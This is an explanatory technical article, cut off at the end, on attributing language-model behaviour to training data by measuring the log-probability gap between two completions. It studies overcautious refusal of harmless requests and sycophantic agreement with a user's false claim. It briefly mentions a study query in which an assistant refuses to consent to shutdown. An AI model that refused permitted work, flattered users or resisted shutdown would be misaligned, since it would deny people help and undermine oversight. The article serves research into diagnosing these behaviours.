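# Contrastive measurement functions in training-data attribution: comparing preferred and dispreferred completions

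## What is being measured when two responses are compared

Training-data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. It usually produces a ranking, in which every training example receives a score and the examples at the top contributed most to the behaviour. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines an attribution method as one that takes a training set and a number that depends on the trained model, and scores each training example by its importance to that number. Choosing a different number can bring different examples to the top. When the question is why a language model gave one kind of answer instead of another, a natural number to use is how much more probable the model makes one response than another response to the same prompt.

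A model's refusal of a harmless request is a useful running example. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 general instructions with answers and 256 safety examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal. The resulting model apologized and refused when asked "How do I blow up a balloon?" The attribution question is which of the 1,280 examples made it refuse rather than comply.

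The direct way to measure the effect of training data is to change the data and retrain. Kim and Kim did this by deleting the boilerplate apology from every safety example while keeping the explanation of why the request was harmful. The retrained model gave instructions for inflating a balloon. On XSTest-Safe, a benchmark of harmless questions with dangerous-sounding wording, compliance rose from 39% to 71%, while compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one benchmark and rose from 2% to 6% on another. This is good evidence about boilerplate apologies in general, but it does not show the effect of individual examples. Measuring those effects the same way would take 1,280 more training runs, even though the dataset is tiny by current standards.

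*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) estimates, without retraining, how a model's predictions would change if it had never had a given training point. When the training loss averages over N examples, each example has a weight of 1/N. The method gives one example a little extra weight, ε, and calculates how fast the trained model changes as ε grows. Setting ε to −1/N approximates deleting the example, and setting it to +1/N approximates adding a second copy. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* uses the second version, considering how adding a copy of the example to the dataset would change the parameters and therefore the outputs.

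To compute a rate of change, the analyst needs a number that varies smoothly with the model's parameters θ and stands in for the behaviour. "The model refused" doesn't work because it is a verdict on a piece of text and has no derivative. The number chosen is the measurement function, f(θ). Park and colleagues call it the model output function, and Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, call it an observable. Much of the earlier work used the loss on a test example. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which applied influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters, used the log-probability of a single completion given its prompt. One of its queries was a response in which an AI assistant declines to consent to being shut down. A measurement function built on a single completion is a one-sided target.

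### The influence score, term by term

For a training example z, the influence score is

I_f(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The rightmost term, ∇L(z, θ), is the gradient of the training loss on z, the direction in parameter space in which that loss rises fastest. The formula has a minus sign because giving z more weight moves the parameters the opposite way, toward a better fit to z.

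H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying the gradient by H⁻¹ shrinks the parameter change in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving that way would worsen the fit to the other examples, and allows a larger change where the loss is nearly flat. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points. The product −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ) is the estimated change in the parameters per unit of extra weight on z.

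The query gradient, ∇f(θ)ᵀ, gives the sensitivity of the measurement function f to each parameter. Its dot product with the parameter shift estimates the change in f.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, the query gradient is 2, the curvature is 6 and the loss gradient on z is −3. The score is then −(2 × 1/6 × −3) = 1. In a training set of 1,280 examples, a second copy of z would raise f by about 1/1,280, or 0.0008. Individual effects are usually this small, and people mostly use the scores to rank training examples. The scores also add up, so if all 256 safety examples had a score of 1, deleting them all would lower f by 0.2. However, this estimate extrapolates linearly from an infinitesimal change, and it becomes less reliable as the change gets larger.

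The derivation assumes that training found the unique minimum of a well-behaved loss, but neural networks rarely meet either condition. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* therefore replaces H with G + λI, where G is an approximation to the Hessian with no negative curvature and λ is a small damping constant that keeps the matrix invertible. The result approximates how the parameters would move to fit z better under a penalty for departing from their current values and the model's current outputs, which may or may not match the effect of retraining. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They attribute this to approximation error, incomplete convergence, and the definition itself, because a change in parameters need not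 accompany a change in behaviour. Retraining is also an imperfect standard, because the effect of leaving out one example is highly sensitive to randomness in the training run, as Sindlinger and colleagues point out.

Nobody can form or invert the full Hessian of a large language model, so practical estimators substitute something cheaper.

- TracIn drops the curvature altogether. It takes the dot product of the training gradient and the query gradient at several saved stages of training and adds up the results, weighting each by the learning rate.
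- K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each layer separately and approximates that layer's curvature by combining two much smaller matrices, which are easy to invert.
- EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) keeps the directions that K-FAC finds and re-estimates how strongly the loss curves along each of them.

The usual lexical baseline is BM25, a search-engine formula that ranks training texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It doesn't use the model or its gradients. If it finds the relevant data as well as a gradient-based method does, the gradients were not worth computing.

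### From one response to the gap between two

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The log-probability of a completion y given a prompt x is the sum over its tokens:

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A three-token completion whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36 and a log-probability of −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02, using natural logarithms. Each term is zero or negative, so adding a token never raises the total, and a full paragraph has a tiny probability even when it is typical of the model's output.

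This makes a one-sided target hard to interpret. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) measured refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by the log-probability of the words "I can't". The model refused 62.7% of the harmful prompts in their data, yet the log-probabilities were very low even for prompts it refused. On one set of harmful prompts, the cut-off that best separated refusals from answers was a predicted log-probability of about −28, which corresponds to a probability below one in a trillion. Presumably the model often uses other words to refuse. It is hard to tell from the log-probability alone whether a refusal is likely.

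People who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened instead of some particular alternative. Yin and Neubig (2022) apply this idea from the philosophy of explanation to language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. In their example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Standard methods for finding the responsible input words tend to pick out the word immediately before the prediction, here "from". That word explains why a verb in "-ing" follows, but not why the verb is "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". When Yin and Neubig asked why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", the word "dog" stood out, and when the alternative was "walking", "stop" did. They got these answers by taking the gradient of the difference between the model's outputs for the two words. Across a set of grammatical tests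 on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the contrastive methods mostly matched the grammatically relevant words better than the ordinary ones did.

Their study concerns words in the input, and extending it to training examples is a further step, but the same ambiguity arises. "Why did the model refuse to explain balloons?" could be a request for the data that taught it polite English, the data that taught it to apologise, or the data that made it decline where it could have helped. Naming the alternative response makes clear which data is meant.

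So take two completions of the same prompt. The preferred completion, y+, is the one whose advantage the analyst wants to explain, and the dispreferred completion, y−, is the alternative. These are only labels, and y+ need not be the better response. In the balloon case y+ is the refusal and y− is the set of instructions. The log-probability gap, or simply the gap, is

gap(x) = log p(y+ | x) − log p(y− | x)

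It can serve as f in the influence formula like any other smooth function of the parameters. Since the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients,

I_gap(z) = −[∇log p(y+ | x) − ∇log p(y− | x)]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ) = I_y+(z) − I_y−(z)

where I_y+ and I_y− are the scores for the two one-sided targets. If a training example has a score of 1.5 for the refusal and −0.5 for the instructions, its score for the gap is 2; an equal effect on both completions cancels. The identity is exact for the estimates, however good or bad those are, as long as both scores use the same parameters and the same stand-in for H. It fails if one first divides each score by the length of its own query gradient. Sindlinger and colleagues normalise their scores in this way before subtracting, so their contrast is a close relative of the gap's influence score and not identical to it.

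### Which way the sign points

A positive score for the gap means that giving the training example more weight widens the gap in favour of y+. With the labels above, a training example with a large positive score pushed the model toward refusing the balloon question, and removing it should make the instructions more likely relative to the refusal.

Published formulas do not all follow this convention. Koh and Liang apply theirs to the loss on a test point, so a positive value means that giving the training example more weight makes the prediction worse. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses the sign, so a positive score marks an example whose removal would lower the model's confidence, which matches the usage here. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) includes the minus sign in its formula for one completion but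 omits it from the later formula that contrasts toxic with safe text. One way to check the sign in unfamiliar code is to use a completion as a one-sided target and score an exact copy of it as a training example, with the loss on the response only. The gradients of the target and the training loss are then equal and opposite, so under the convention used here the score must be positive if H is positive definite.

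The order of subtraction also varies. Work on error tracing, which looks for bad training data to delete, often puts the faulty output first. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, subtract the influence on a human-corrected output from the influence on the model's mistaken one. Lam, Hasler and Hieber (2022), in *Analyzing the Use of Influence Functions for Instance-Specific Data Filtering*, do the same with the gradients of a faulty translation and a cleaner one. In both papers, a high score marks a training example as a suspected cause of the error. The signs and the ranking are therefore the reverse of those produced when y+ is the good response. The balloon example matches the error-tracing order because the refusal is the mistake there.

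### The gap as log-odds

The gap has a plain meaning in terms of probability. Suppose that the refusal and the instructions were the only two responses available. The probability of the refusal would then be

p(y+) / (p(y+) + p(y−)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)) = σ(gap)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any real number into a probability between 0 and 1. To get the middle expression, divide top and bottom by p(y+) and note that p(y−)/p(y+) equals e^(−gap). The gap is thus the log-odds of y+ against y−.

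Suppose the refusal has a log-probability of −20 and the instructions −22. The probabilities of these exact strings are roughly two in a billion and three in ten billion. The gap is 2, so the odds in favor of the refusal are e², or about 7.4 to 1, and σ(2) is 0.88. If a change to the training data lowered the gap to 0, the two strings would be equally likely and σ would be 0.5. The 0.88 is not the chance that the model refuses, because the model puts almost all of its probability on other wordings of refusals and instructions. The gap could also rise while this refusal became less likely, if the log-probability of the instructions fell even more.

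The measurement function could instead be σ(gap). For a single prompt, this would not change the ranking of training examples. By the chain rule, the gradient of any increasing function of the gap is the gradient of the gap times a positive number, so every training example's score is multiplied by the same factor. The factor matters when scores are averaged over several prompts, because σ is nearly flat where the model strongly favours one response, and those prompts would contribute little to the average. Park and colleagues regard the raw logit as the natural output function for binary logistic regression, and the gap is that logit for a choice between two responses.

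The same reasoning explains why the contrast took a while to attract attention. Ladhak and colleagues observe that it is unnecessary in binary classification, because raising the probability of the correct class must lower that of the other. With two classes, log p(y+) equals log σ(gap), which increases with the gap, so the one-sided target gives the same ranking as the contrast. In open-ended text, however, the probabilities of a refusal and a helpful answer can rise together while those of other possible responses fall.

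### Comparisons in the training data

So far the training examples have been ordinary texts, and only the measurement function has involved a comparison. Developers also train chat models on comparisons. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, with a label showing which response a human or AI judge preferred. A reward model learns from such pairs to give any response a single score, with higher scores for responses that judges would tend to favour. Developers then use reinforcement learning to steer a language model toward high-scoring responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves, raising the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, as measured against a fixed reference model.

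The influence formula keeps the same general form, but L(z, θ) is now a loss on a pair of responses. A training pair in which the judge preferred a refusal to a recipe for explosives may well raise the gap on the balloon question, and the pair's influence score would estimate the size of that increase. A reward model assigns no probabilities to tokens, so the corresponding measurement function is the reward gap, the difference between the scores it gives two responses to the same prompt.

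## What the subtraction removes and what it leaves

With a one-sided target, any training example that makes the response more likely gets a positive score, whatever the reason. If examples that teach grammar or the word "balloon" increase the likelihood of the balloon refusal more than examples that teach the model to decline harmless requests, they fill the top of the ranking.

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, ran into this problem while looking for harmful conversations in fine-tuning data. In two separate experiments, they hid 97 and 65 such conversations among about 41,600 benign ones, then tried to trace the fine-tuned model's harmful answers back to them. Most words in a long harmful answer are ordinary filler, so both benign and unsafe data influence it. The tokens that carried the harmful content had stronger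 gradients individually, but there were so many filler tokens that they dominated the total. Pan and colleagues got around this by using a small set of hand-checked unsafe training examples as the target instead of the model's answers, which works only for someone who has already found some of the bad data.

Format causes a similar problem. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) took questions from five benchmarks and wrote the answers in seven formats, such as true/false, a choice of four letters, or structured data. They compared the gradients by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. After correcting for noise, they found a cosine near 0.4 between gradients from different benchmarks in the same format, and near 0 between gradients from the same benchmark in two different kinds of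 format. A training example can therefore match a query mainly because both answers are a single letter.

Decoy documents can make attribution with a one-sided target fail almost completely. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value. They then added documents that copied the wording of the test questions but described an irrelevant function. With these decoys in the data, the TRAK method recovered almost none of the documents that had taught the facts.

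*Concept Influence* (2026) also argues that scores computed on specific examples depend too much on the syntax of the prompt. It proposes replacing the query gradient with the gradient of a concept's activation inside the model. This requires a vector for the concept, whereas measuring the gap between preferred and dispreferred completions requires only a second response.

### What cancels, token by token

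At each position, a language model computes a raw number for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. If ℓ_v is the logit of token v, then

p(v) = e^(ℓ_v) / Z, where Z = Σᵤ e^(ℓ_u)

and so log p(v) = ℓ_v − log Z. The normaliser Z involves every token in the vocabulary. For two candidates a and b at the same position, however,

log p(a) − log p(b) = (ℓ_a − log Z) − (ℓ_b − log Z) = ℓ_a − ℓ_b

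Subtracting log p(b) from log p(a) cancels the normaliser and its gradient. For a single token, the gradient of log p(a) is ∇ℓ_a − Σᵤ p(u)∇ℓ_u, which compares the gradient of a's logit with a probability-weighted average over the whole vocabulary. The gradient of the gap between the two log-probabilities is ∇ℓ_a − ∇ℓ_b. Suppose a has a logit of 3 and b has a logit of 1, and a change in the training data adds 1 to both and leaves all the others unchanged. Both tokens become more likely, but the gap stays at 2.

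Full responses take a little more work. Suppose both responses to the balloon question open with "To blow up a balloon". The refusal continues "would be dangerous, so I can't explain it" and the instructions continue "you should stretch it first". Write c for the common opening, a and b for the first tokens that differ ("would" and "you"), and r+ and r− for whatever follows. The gap splits into three brackets:

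gap = [log p(c | x) − log p(c | x)] + [ℓ_a − ℓ_b] + [log p(r+ | x, c, a) − log p(r− | x, c, b)]

The first bracket contains the same tokens in the same context, so it and its gradient are zero for any setting of the parameters. The second is the one-token case. In the third, nothing has to cancel exactly. The word "it" occurs in both continuations, but after "explain" in one and after "stretch" in the other. If its log-probability is −0.5 after "explain" and −1.2 after "stretch", it adds 0.7 to the gap. A training example that teaches the use of pronouns would probably raise both log-probabilities, and the subtraction removes only the increase they share.

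Minimal pairs keep the third bracket small. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies grammar with pairs such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". Its models treat each word as one token, so everything before the last word cancels and the gap is the difference between two logits, apart from any punctuation at the end.

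The common opening still affects the gradient of the difference, even though the terms for predicting it have cancelled, because the model computes the logits of "themselves" and "herself" from the words before them. A purely lexical method such as BM25 lacks this dependence. BM25 adds up a separate score for each query word, so the contrast between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" keeps only the two country names. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that a sentence that mentions France alone then scores about as well as one that mentions both Paris and France.

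### A toy ranking

Write the query gradients of the two completions as s + d+ and s + d−, where s is the shared component. Subtracting gives

(s + d+) − (s + d−) = d+ − d−

The split is not unique, since one can move any vector from s into both d+ and d− without changing their difference. Because the influence score is linear in the query gradient, s contributes equally to a training example's scores for the two completions. The table gives invented scores for three training documents in the balloon case.

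| Training document | Score for the refusal | Score for the instructions | Score for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to party decorations, including balloons | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| Refusal to explain how to kill a frozen computer program | 1.2 | −0.8 | 2.0 |
| Recipe for lentil soup | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

When the refusal alone is the target, the party guide ranks first by a wide margin, so someone trying to fix the model's excessive caution would start by examining a harmless text about balloons. Measuring the gap between the two responses instead reverses the order of the first two documents. The example that teaches unnecessary refusal now ranks first, and the party guide falls level with the soup recipe because it raised both responses by nearly the same amount.

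Sindlinger and colleagues divide each score by the length of its own query gradient before subtracting. This scales the two copies of the shared component differently, so they no longer fully cancel. Suppose the lengths are 10 for the refusal and 8 for the instructions. The party guide's score becomes 5.0/10 − 4.9/8 = −0.11, and the guide now appears to work against the refusal. The same issue comes up when researchers measure the importance of input words by the length of a gradient. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) subtracts the two answers' gradients before taking the length, so the common part cancels.

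### Two possible outputs and many

The earlier point that contrast adds nothing when only two outputs are possible has a short proof. Write p for p(y+), so that p(y−) = 1 − p. Then

gap = log p − log(1 − p)

∇gap = ∇p/p + ∇p/(1 − p) = ∇p / (p(1 − p))

∇log p = ∇p/p = (1 − p)∇gap

Every training example's score for y+ is therefore its score for the gap multiplied by 1 − p. This factor is positive and the same for every example, so the two rankings are identical. If p is 0.88, an example with a gap score of 2 has a y+ score of 0.24.

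Yu and colleagues use this identity with every other token in the vocabulary taking the place of y−. They replace log p with the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], and note that the two gradients point in the same direction. A consequence is that comparing a response with everything else the model could have written gains nothing on a single prompt. The ranking is the one-sided ranking again, and to get a different one the analyst has to name a particular alternative. (Yu and colleagues' change does alter their rankings, but that is because they also apply it to each token of the training documents, where the factor 1 − p varies from token to token.)

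Once the model can produce other outputs, the one-sided target contains a second term. Let P = p(y+) + p(y−) be the total probability of the pair, and let q = p(y+)/P be the share that goes to y+, which equals σ(gap). Then log p(y+) = log P + log q. The two-output proof applies to q, so

∇log p(y+) = ∇log P + (1 − q)∇gap

∇log p(y−) = ∇log P − q∇gap

A natural choice for the shared component is therefore ∇log P. Training can make the refusal more likely by moving probability from all other texts to the pair, which raises P, or by moving probability from the instructions to the refusal. Only the second helps explain why the model refused instead of helping. When there are only two possible outputs, P is always 1, so ∇log P is zero. In open-ended text, P is tiny (about two in a billion for the pair of balloon responses in the earlier log-odds example), so it can grow by a very large factor.

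In the toy scores, with q at 0.88, the first term accounts for 4.99 of the party guide's 5.0 for the refusal and 0.96 of the 1.2 for the document about the frozen program. Most of the second document's one-sided score is therefore unrelated to the choice between refusing and helping, even though that document is the right answer to the question.

Ladhak and colleagues make this argument in words, saying that many of the ways to make a correct summary more probable do not make the wrong one less probable. For example, if the wrong summary says China reached a quarter-final that England actually reached, any report of a football tournament could raise the probability of both summaries. They exempt binary classification and tasks with a few classes, which is reasonable as a rule of thumb, but the proof covers only two classes. With three classes, probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 can become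 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the first two rise together.

Dai and colleagues effectively keep log q and drop log P. Their measurement function is log σ(gap), written as a loss with the opposite sign and averaged over many minimal pairs. For one pair, this equals the one-sided target if only those two sentences were possible, and it ranks training examples exactly as the gap does. Across pairs the ranking can differ, because the factor 1 − q weights each pair's contribution. A pair with a gap of 2 gets a weight of 0.12 and a pair with a gap of −2 gets 0.88, so the average concentrates on pairs where the model's grammar is weak or wrong. Averaging σ(gap) instead would give less weight to pairs the model gets badly wrong, as well as to those it gets clearly right.

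### What survives

Subtraction helps only to the extent that the two query gradients resemble each other. If they have equal length and a cosine of k, their difference is √(2(1 − k)) times as long as either one. At a cosine of 0.9, the difference is 0.45 times as long, so the subtraction has removed much of the original gradient. At 0.5 the difference is as long as either gradient, and at 0 it is 1.41 times as long. Below 0.5, the subtraction adds more from the second response than it removes from the first.

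Kim and colleagues found cosines near 0 across different kinds of format, even for the same questions, which is a problem for a carelessly chosen pair. If the refusal is a plain sentence and the instructions are a numbered list, the two may have hardly any shared component to remove. Training examples written in plain sentences would then tend to score high and numbered lists low, whether or not they refuse anything. Kim and colleagues measured short answers to benchmark questions, and longer responses in ordinary prose may well have more in common. Still, format is the first explanation to suspect when the top examples in a gap ranking look alike.

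The subtraction also leaves the effect of length in place. Suppose the refusal has 12 tokens and the instructions have 150, and a training document that improves the model's English raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01. The refusal gains 0.12 and the instructions gain 1.5, so the gap falls by 1.38. The document looks like a strong influence against refusing, even though it only improved the model's English. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens is one correction, but it changes the quantity being explained.

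Rare words carry extra weight because, by Yu and colleagues' identity, the gradient of a token's log-probability is 1 − p times the gradient of its log-odds, where p is the probability the model gives the token. A token with a probability of 0.99 keeps 1% of its log-odds gradient, and one with a probability of 0.01 keeps 99%. If the refusal warns of "asphyxiation" and the instructions contain no word as unusual, that one word can outweigh a string of predictable ones, and medical texts may rank higher because they contain it.

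Register is harder to judge. If the refusal apologises and the instructions don't, examples full of apologies will keep positive scores. These scores may reflect more than style, since Kim and Kim's retraining showed that boilerplate apologies do cause refusals of harmless requests. But the subtraction can't separate a feature that causes the behaviour from one that happens to accompany it in this pair. To find out whether apologetic examples influence the choice to refuse rather than the apologetic style, one would have to write a y− that apologises and then helps.

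Finally, a training example can affect both responses in the same direction but by different amounts. Instructions for inflating a balloon require more knowledge of balloons than a refusal does. If the party guide had scored 5.0 for the refusal and 9.0 for the instructions, its gap score would be −4.0, the largest in the table by absolute value. The guide would appear to be the strongest influence against refusal, though it contains neither refusals nor answers to requests. This probably happens often when one response contains more information about the subject than the other.

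### What the subtraction loses

The party guide and the soup recipe both have a gap score of 0.1, but for different reasons. The recipe has little effect on either response. The guide has a large effect on both, and if it were the only text about balloons in the training data, a model trained without it might produce something confused instead of either response. A gap score near zero means that the example has little effect on the model's preference between y+ and y−, not that the model would have behaved the same way without it. The two one-sided scores are worth keeping because they distinguish these cases.

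Knowledge of the subject cancels to the extent that both responses depend on it. Suppose a user insists that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. An honest response corrects the user and a sycophantic one agrees. Both depend on knowledge of what the Great Wall is, so texts that describe it should largely cancel. The honest response also depends on the fact that the wall is not visible from that distance. An article that debunks the myth should therefore raise the probability of the honest response more than that of the sycophantic one, and keep a positive gap score even if it has nothing to do with how to treat a mistaken user. An analyst who wants only the examples that taught candour would have to use a different pair, or average over questions on many subjects.

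Sometimes the analyst wants to study the shared component. An analyst who wants to find where the model learned enough about balloons to give instructions should use the instructions as a one-sided target, because a contrast with the refusal would discard part of what they are looking for.

### The logit difference in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers adopted the same subtraction for much the same reason. In activation patching, they save a model's activations on one prompt, then run the model on a second prompt, replace one component's activation with the saved value, and see how the output changes. A standard test sentence is "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". The usual metric is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". As the softmax derivation shows, this equals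 the gap for a one-token completion.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, justify the logit difference with a hypothetical attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) that raises the logits of all names. The head helps the model produce a name but plays no part in choosing Mary over John. The logit difference excludes the head's effect, while the logit or probability of "Mary" alone might include it. The head corresponds to the party guide in the toy ranking.

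Zhang and Nanda also argue against using plain probability. A probability can't fall below zero, so if the altered prompt has already brought the probability of "Mary" down to 0.03, a component that works against the right answer can lower it by at most 0.03. In their tests on GPT-2 small, they found two such heads using the logit difference but only one using probability. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the components of a transformer add their outputs to a running sum, and that the logit difference is almost a linear function of this sum. A component can therefore add 1 to the logit difference whatever the other components do. But adding 2 to a logit could raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started.

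Only the argument about shared boosts fully applies to training data. Influence functions work with infinitesimal changes, so by the chain rule, probability and log-probability rank training examples identically on a single prompt. The floor at zero matters for large interventions, such as replacing an activation or retraining without hundreds of documents. Linearity in a sum of activations is also of little use for predicting how the gap responds to changes in the parameters.

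Some interpretability work compares one answer with all the others. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama-2 to complete a factual sentence with one word but forbade the correct word, for example "California" as the location of the Golden Gate Bridge. To find the components that suppress the forbidden word, they measured its log-odds against the rest of the vocabulary. They chose log-odds because the contributions of independent pieces of evidence would add up if the model combined them by Bayes' rule. The metric suits their question of why the model avoids a word, rather than why it prefers a particular substitute. But it can't exclude a component that lowers the scores of all state names together, whereas comparing "California" with "Nevada" could.

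Like any gap, the logit difference can rise because the wrong answer's logit fell rather than because the right answer's rose, and Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two separately. They are especially concerned about patches that damage the model. Suppose that on the altered prompt the model gives the wrong answer, "John", a probability of 0.8 and the right answer, "Mary", 0.1, a logit difference of −2.1. A patch that breaks the model and makes all tokens equally likely raises the difference to 0, which looks like a large improvement even though the model has lost information. The same thing could happen with training data. When a model strongly prefers y−, an example that only makes its predictions less confident can get a positive gap score without teaching the model anything that favours y+.

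## Choosing the two completions

How much the subtraction removes depends on the two completions the analyst chooses. Sindlinger and colleagues consider suitable pairs unavailable outside benchmarks of minimal pairs, because the contrast needs a second completion and someone who knows which of the two is correct. This is less of an obstacle when explaining a response the model has already given, because that response is one half of the pair and the analyst can write or sample the other. It is harder to make the two differ only in the behaviour to be explained, which takes four steps.

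1. Name the property precisely enough that another person could sort responses by it. "Refuses a harmless request" passes this test. "Is overcautious" covers refusals, warnings and vague answers, which the model may have learned from different data.
2. Write or sample y+, a response that has the property.
3. Produce y− by changing that property and as little else as possible.
4. List the differences that remain, such as length, format, apologies, unusual words and facts mentioned, and rewrite until the list is short.

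In the balloon case, a first attempt might compare "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" with a numbered list of five steps. These completions differ in whether they refuse, but also in apology, format, length and knowledge of balloons. A more closely matched pair would be "I can't help you with that, since balloons are dangerous" and "I can help you with that, since balloons are simple".

When the pair is made this close, the model might never write either sentence. Improbable words in y− can then dominate the scores. Printing the log-probability of every token in both completions helps to detect this. If one token is at −12 and the others are near −1, the ranking will probably depend largely on that token.

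### Where pairs come from

Human post-edits give the closest pairs for ordinary text. An editor corrects only the faulty part of the model's output, as in the corrected summaries that Ladhak and colleagues used. Everything before the first edit cancels exactly, and most of what follows is the same text in a slightly different context. The model usually assigns a lower probability to the editor's wording than to its own, so some of the contrast may reflect unfamiliar phrasing. Editors also tend to make changes nobody asked for, and their time is expensive.

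Many datasets already include a reference answer written by someone who never saw the model's output. Using it takes no extra work, but it can differ from the model's response in vocabulary, length and the order of information. A reference translation may phrase a whole sentence differently without being any more correct. If the model wrote one completion and a person wrote the other, the difference between machine and human style also affects every token.

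Sampling avoids that problem. The analyst draws perhaps 50 responses to the balloon question, sorts them into refusals and answers, and takes one of each. Both are then in the model's own style and reasonably probable. They still differ in length and content, and any single sample has quirks, so averaging over several pairs is better. Sampling fails when the model almost never produces one of the two kinds. An extra instruction such as "agree with the user" can elicit the missing kind, but the text may carry traces of the instruction even after the analyst removes it from the prompt.

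Contrasting two completions cancels the most when both follow a fixed template. For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues used a benchmark that expresses each relation in three ways, such as "X was born in Y" and "The birthplace of X is Y", and changes only the entity in the Y slot. Some of their grammatical pairs contain the same words in a different order ("Which girls ran?" and "Which ran girls?"), so vocabulary cannot explain the gap. The template's wording can still affect the result. A model may handle one phrasing unusually well, which is a reason to use several. It is also uncertain whether models behave similarly on templates and in conversation.

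The last source is a pair of checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages of training. The later checkpoint's response becomes y+ and the earlier one's becomes y−. This suits the question of what a training stage changed, and some developers, including OLMo 2's, publish the necessary checkpoints. But a training stage changes many things at once. If fine-tuning made the model more cautious and also taught it to write in bullet points, the gap will reflect both changes. Checkpoint pairs are therefore better for discovering differences than for isolating one, and the analyst may want to rewrite one of the responses after seeing what changed.

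### A refusal pair

The shortest way to represent a refusal is by its opening words. Habibi and colleagues use "I can't" as their target, adding the probabilities of two spellings that differ only in the type of apostrophe. They report that this target covers about 88% of the refusals in 11,000 labelled responses. On a balanced sample, it had an AUROC of 0.764, meaning that a randomly chosen refused prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen answered one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

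The 88% is hard to reconcile with the very low log-probabilities in the same study, since a model that usually opens its refusals with "I can't" should give those words a high probability. The AUROC is probably more reliable, and it indicates a moderately good signal. Habibi and colleagues also acknowledge that training examples will get too little credit if their influence appears in subtler forms of refusal. In their experiment, they added "I can't provide this." to the start of every refusal in the training data to match the target. That makes sense when testing a method, but an analyst studying an existing model can't rewrite the data it was trained on.

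Adding a second completion turns the prefix into a contrast. The tokenizer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct splits "I can't" into "I", "can" and "'t". If y− is "I can help", the first two tokens cancel and

gap = log p("'t" | x, "I can") − log p("help" | x, "I can")

which is a difference between two logits. If the model gives "'t" a probability of 0.6 at that point and "help" 0.3, the gap is log 2, or 0.69. A training example that merely teaches the model to begin with "I can" has no direct effect on this number.

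However, the number describes a choice that may rarely arise. If the model normally opens with "To blow up a balloon" and writes "I can" in only one of 100 responses, what it writes after "I can" has little to do with its usual behaviour. Choosing "To blow" as y− compares openings the model actually uses, but then the first-person "I" no longer cancels, so training examples that begin with "I" will score higher whether they refuse or help.

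Another common measure is refusal log-odds, usually defined as comparing the total probability of first tokens that typically open a refusal with that of all other tokens. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) used it to study Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*. The measure follows behaviour to some extent. When they removed an internal direction associated with refusal throughout the model, the log-odds on 64 harmful prompts fell from 4.9 to −12.6, and the refusal rate in freely written responses fell from above 90% to 6% in one test and 31% in another. Including several openings improves coverage, but the measure still gives a one-sided ranking for a single prompt because the alternative is every other token.

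A whole refusal includes the reason the model gives, which can matter because apologies and explanations can have different effects on behaviour, as Kim and Kim's retraining showed. A three-token prefix can't distinguish between the two. The whole response also adds more words and facts to the comparison, and usually a difference in length.

Researchers don't have to choose between the two. Since log-probabilities add up over tokens, the gap for the whole pair is the gap for the opening plus the gap for the rest, and the influence scores divide in the same way. Suppose a training example scores 2.0 for the whole pair, with 0.2 from the opening, which declines the request, and 1.8 from the explanation, which warns about the danger. That example affected the explanation much more than the opening.

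### A sycophancy pair

In the earlier example, a user insists that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The sycophantic answer is y+ and the honest one is y−. Recent work on sycophancy computes the margin between such answers in several ways.

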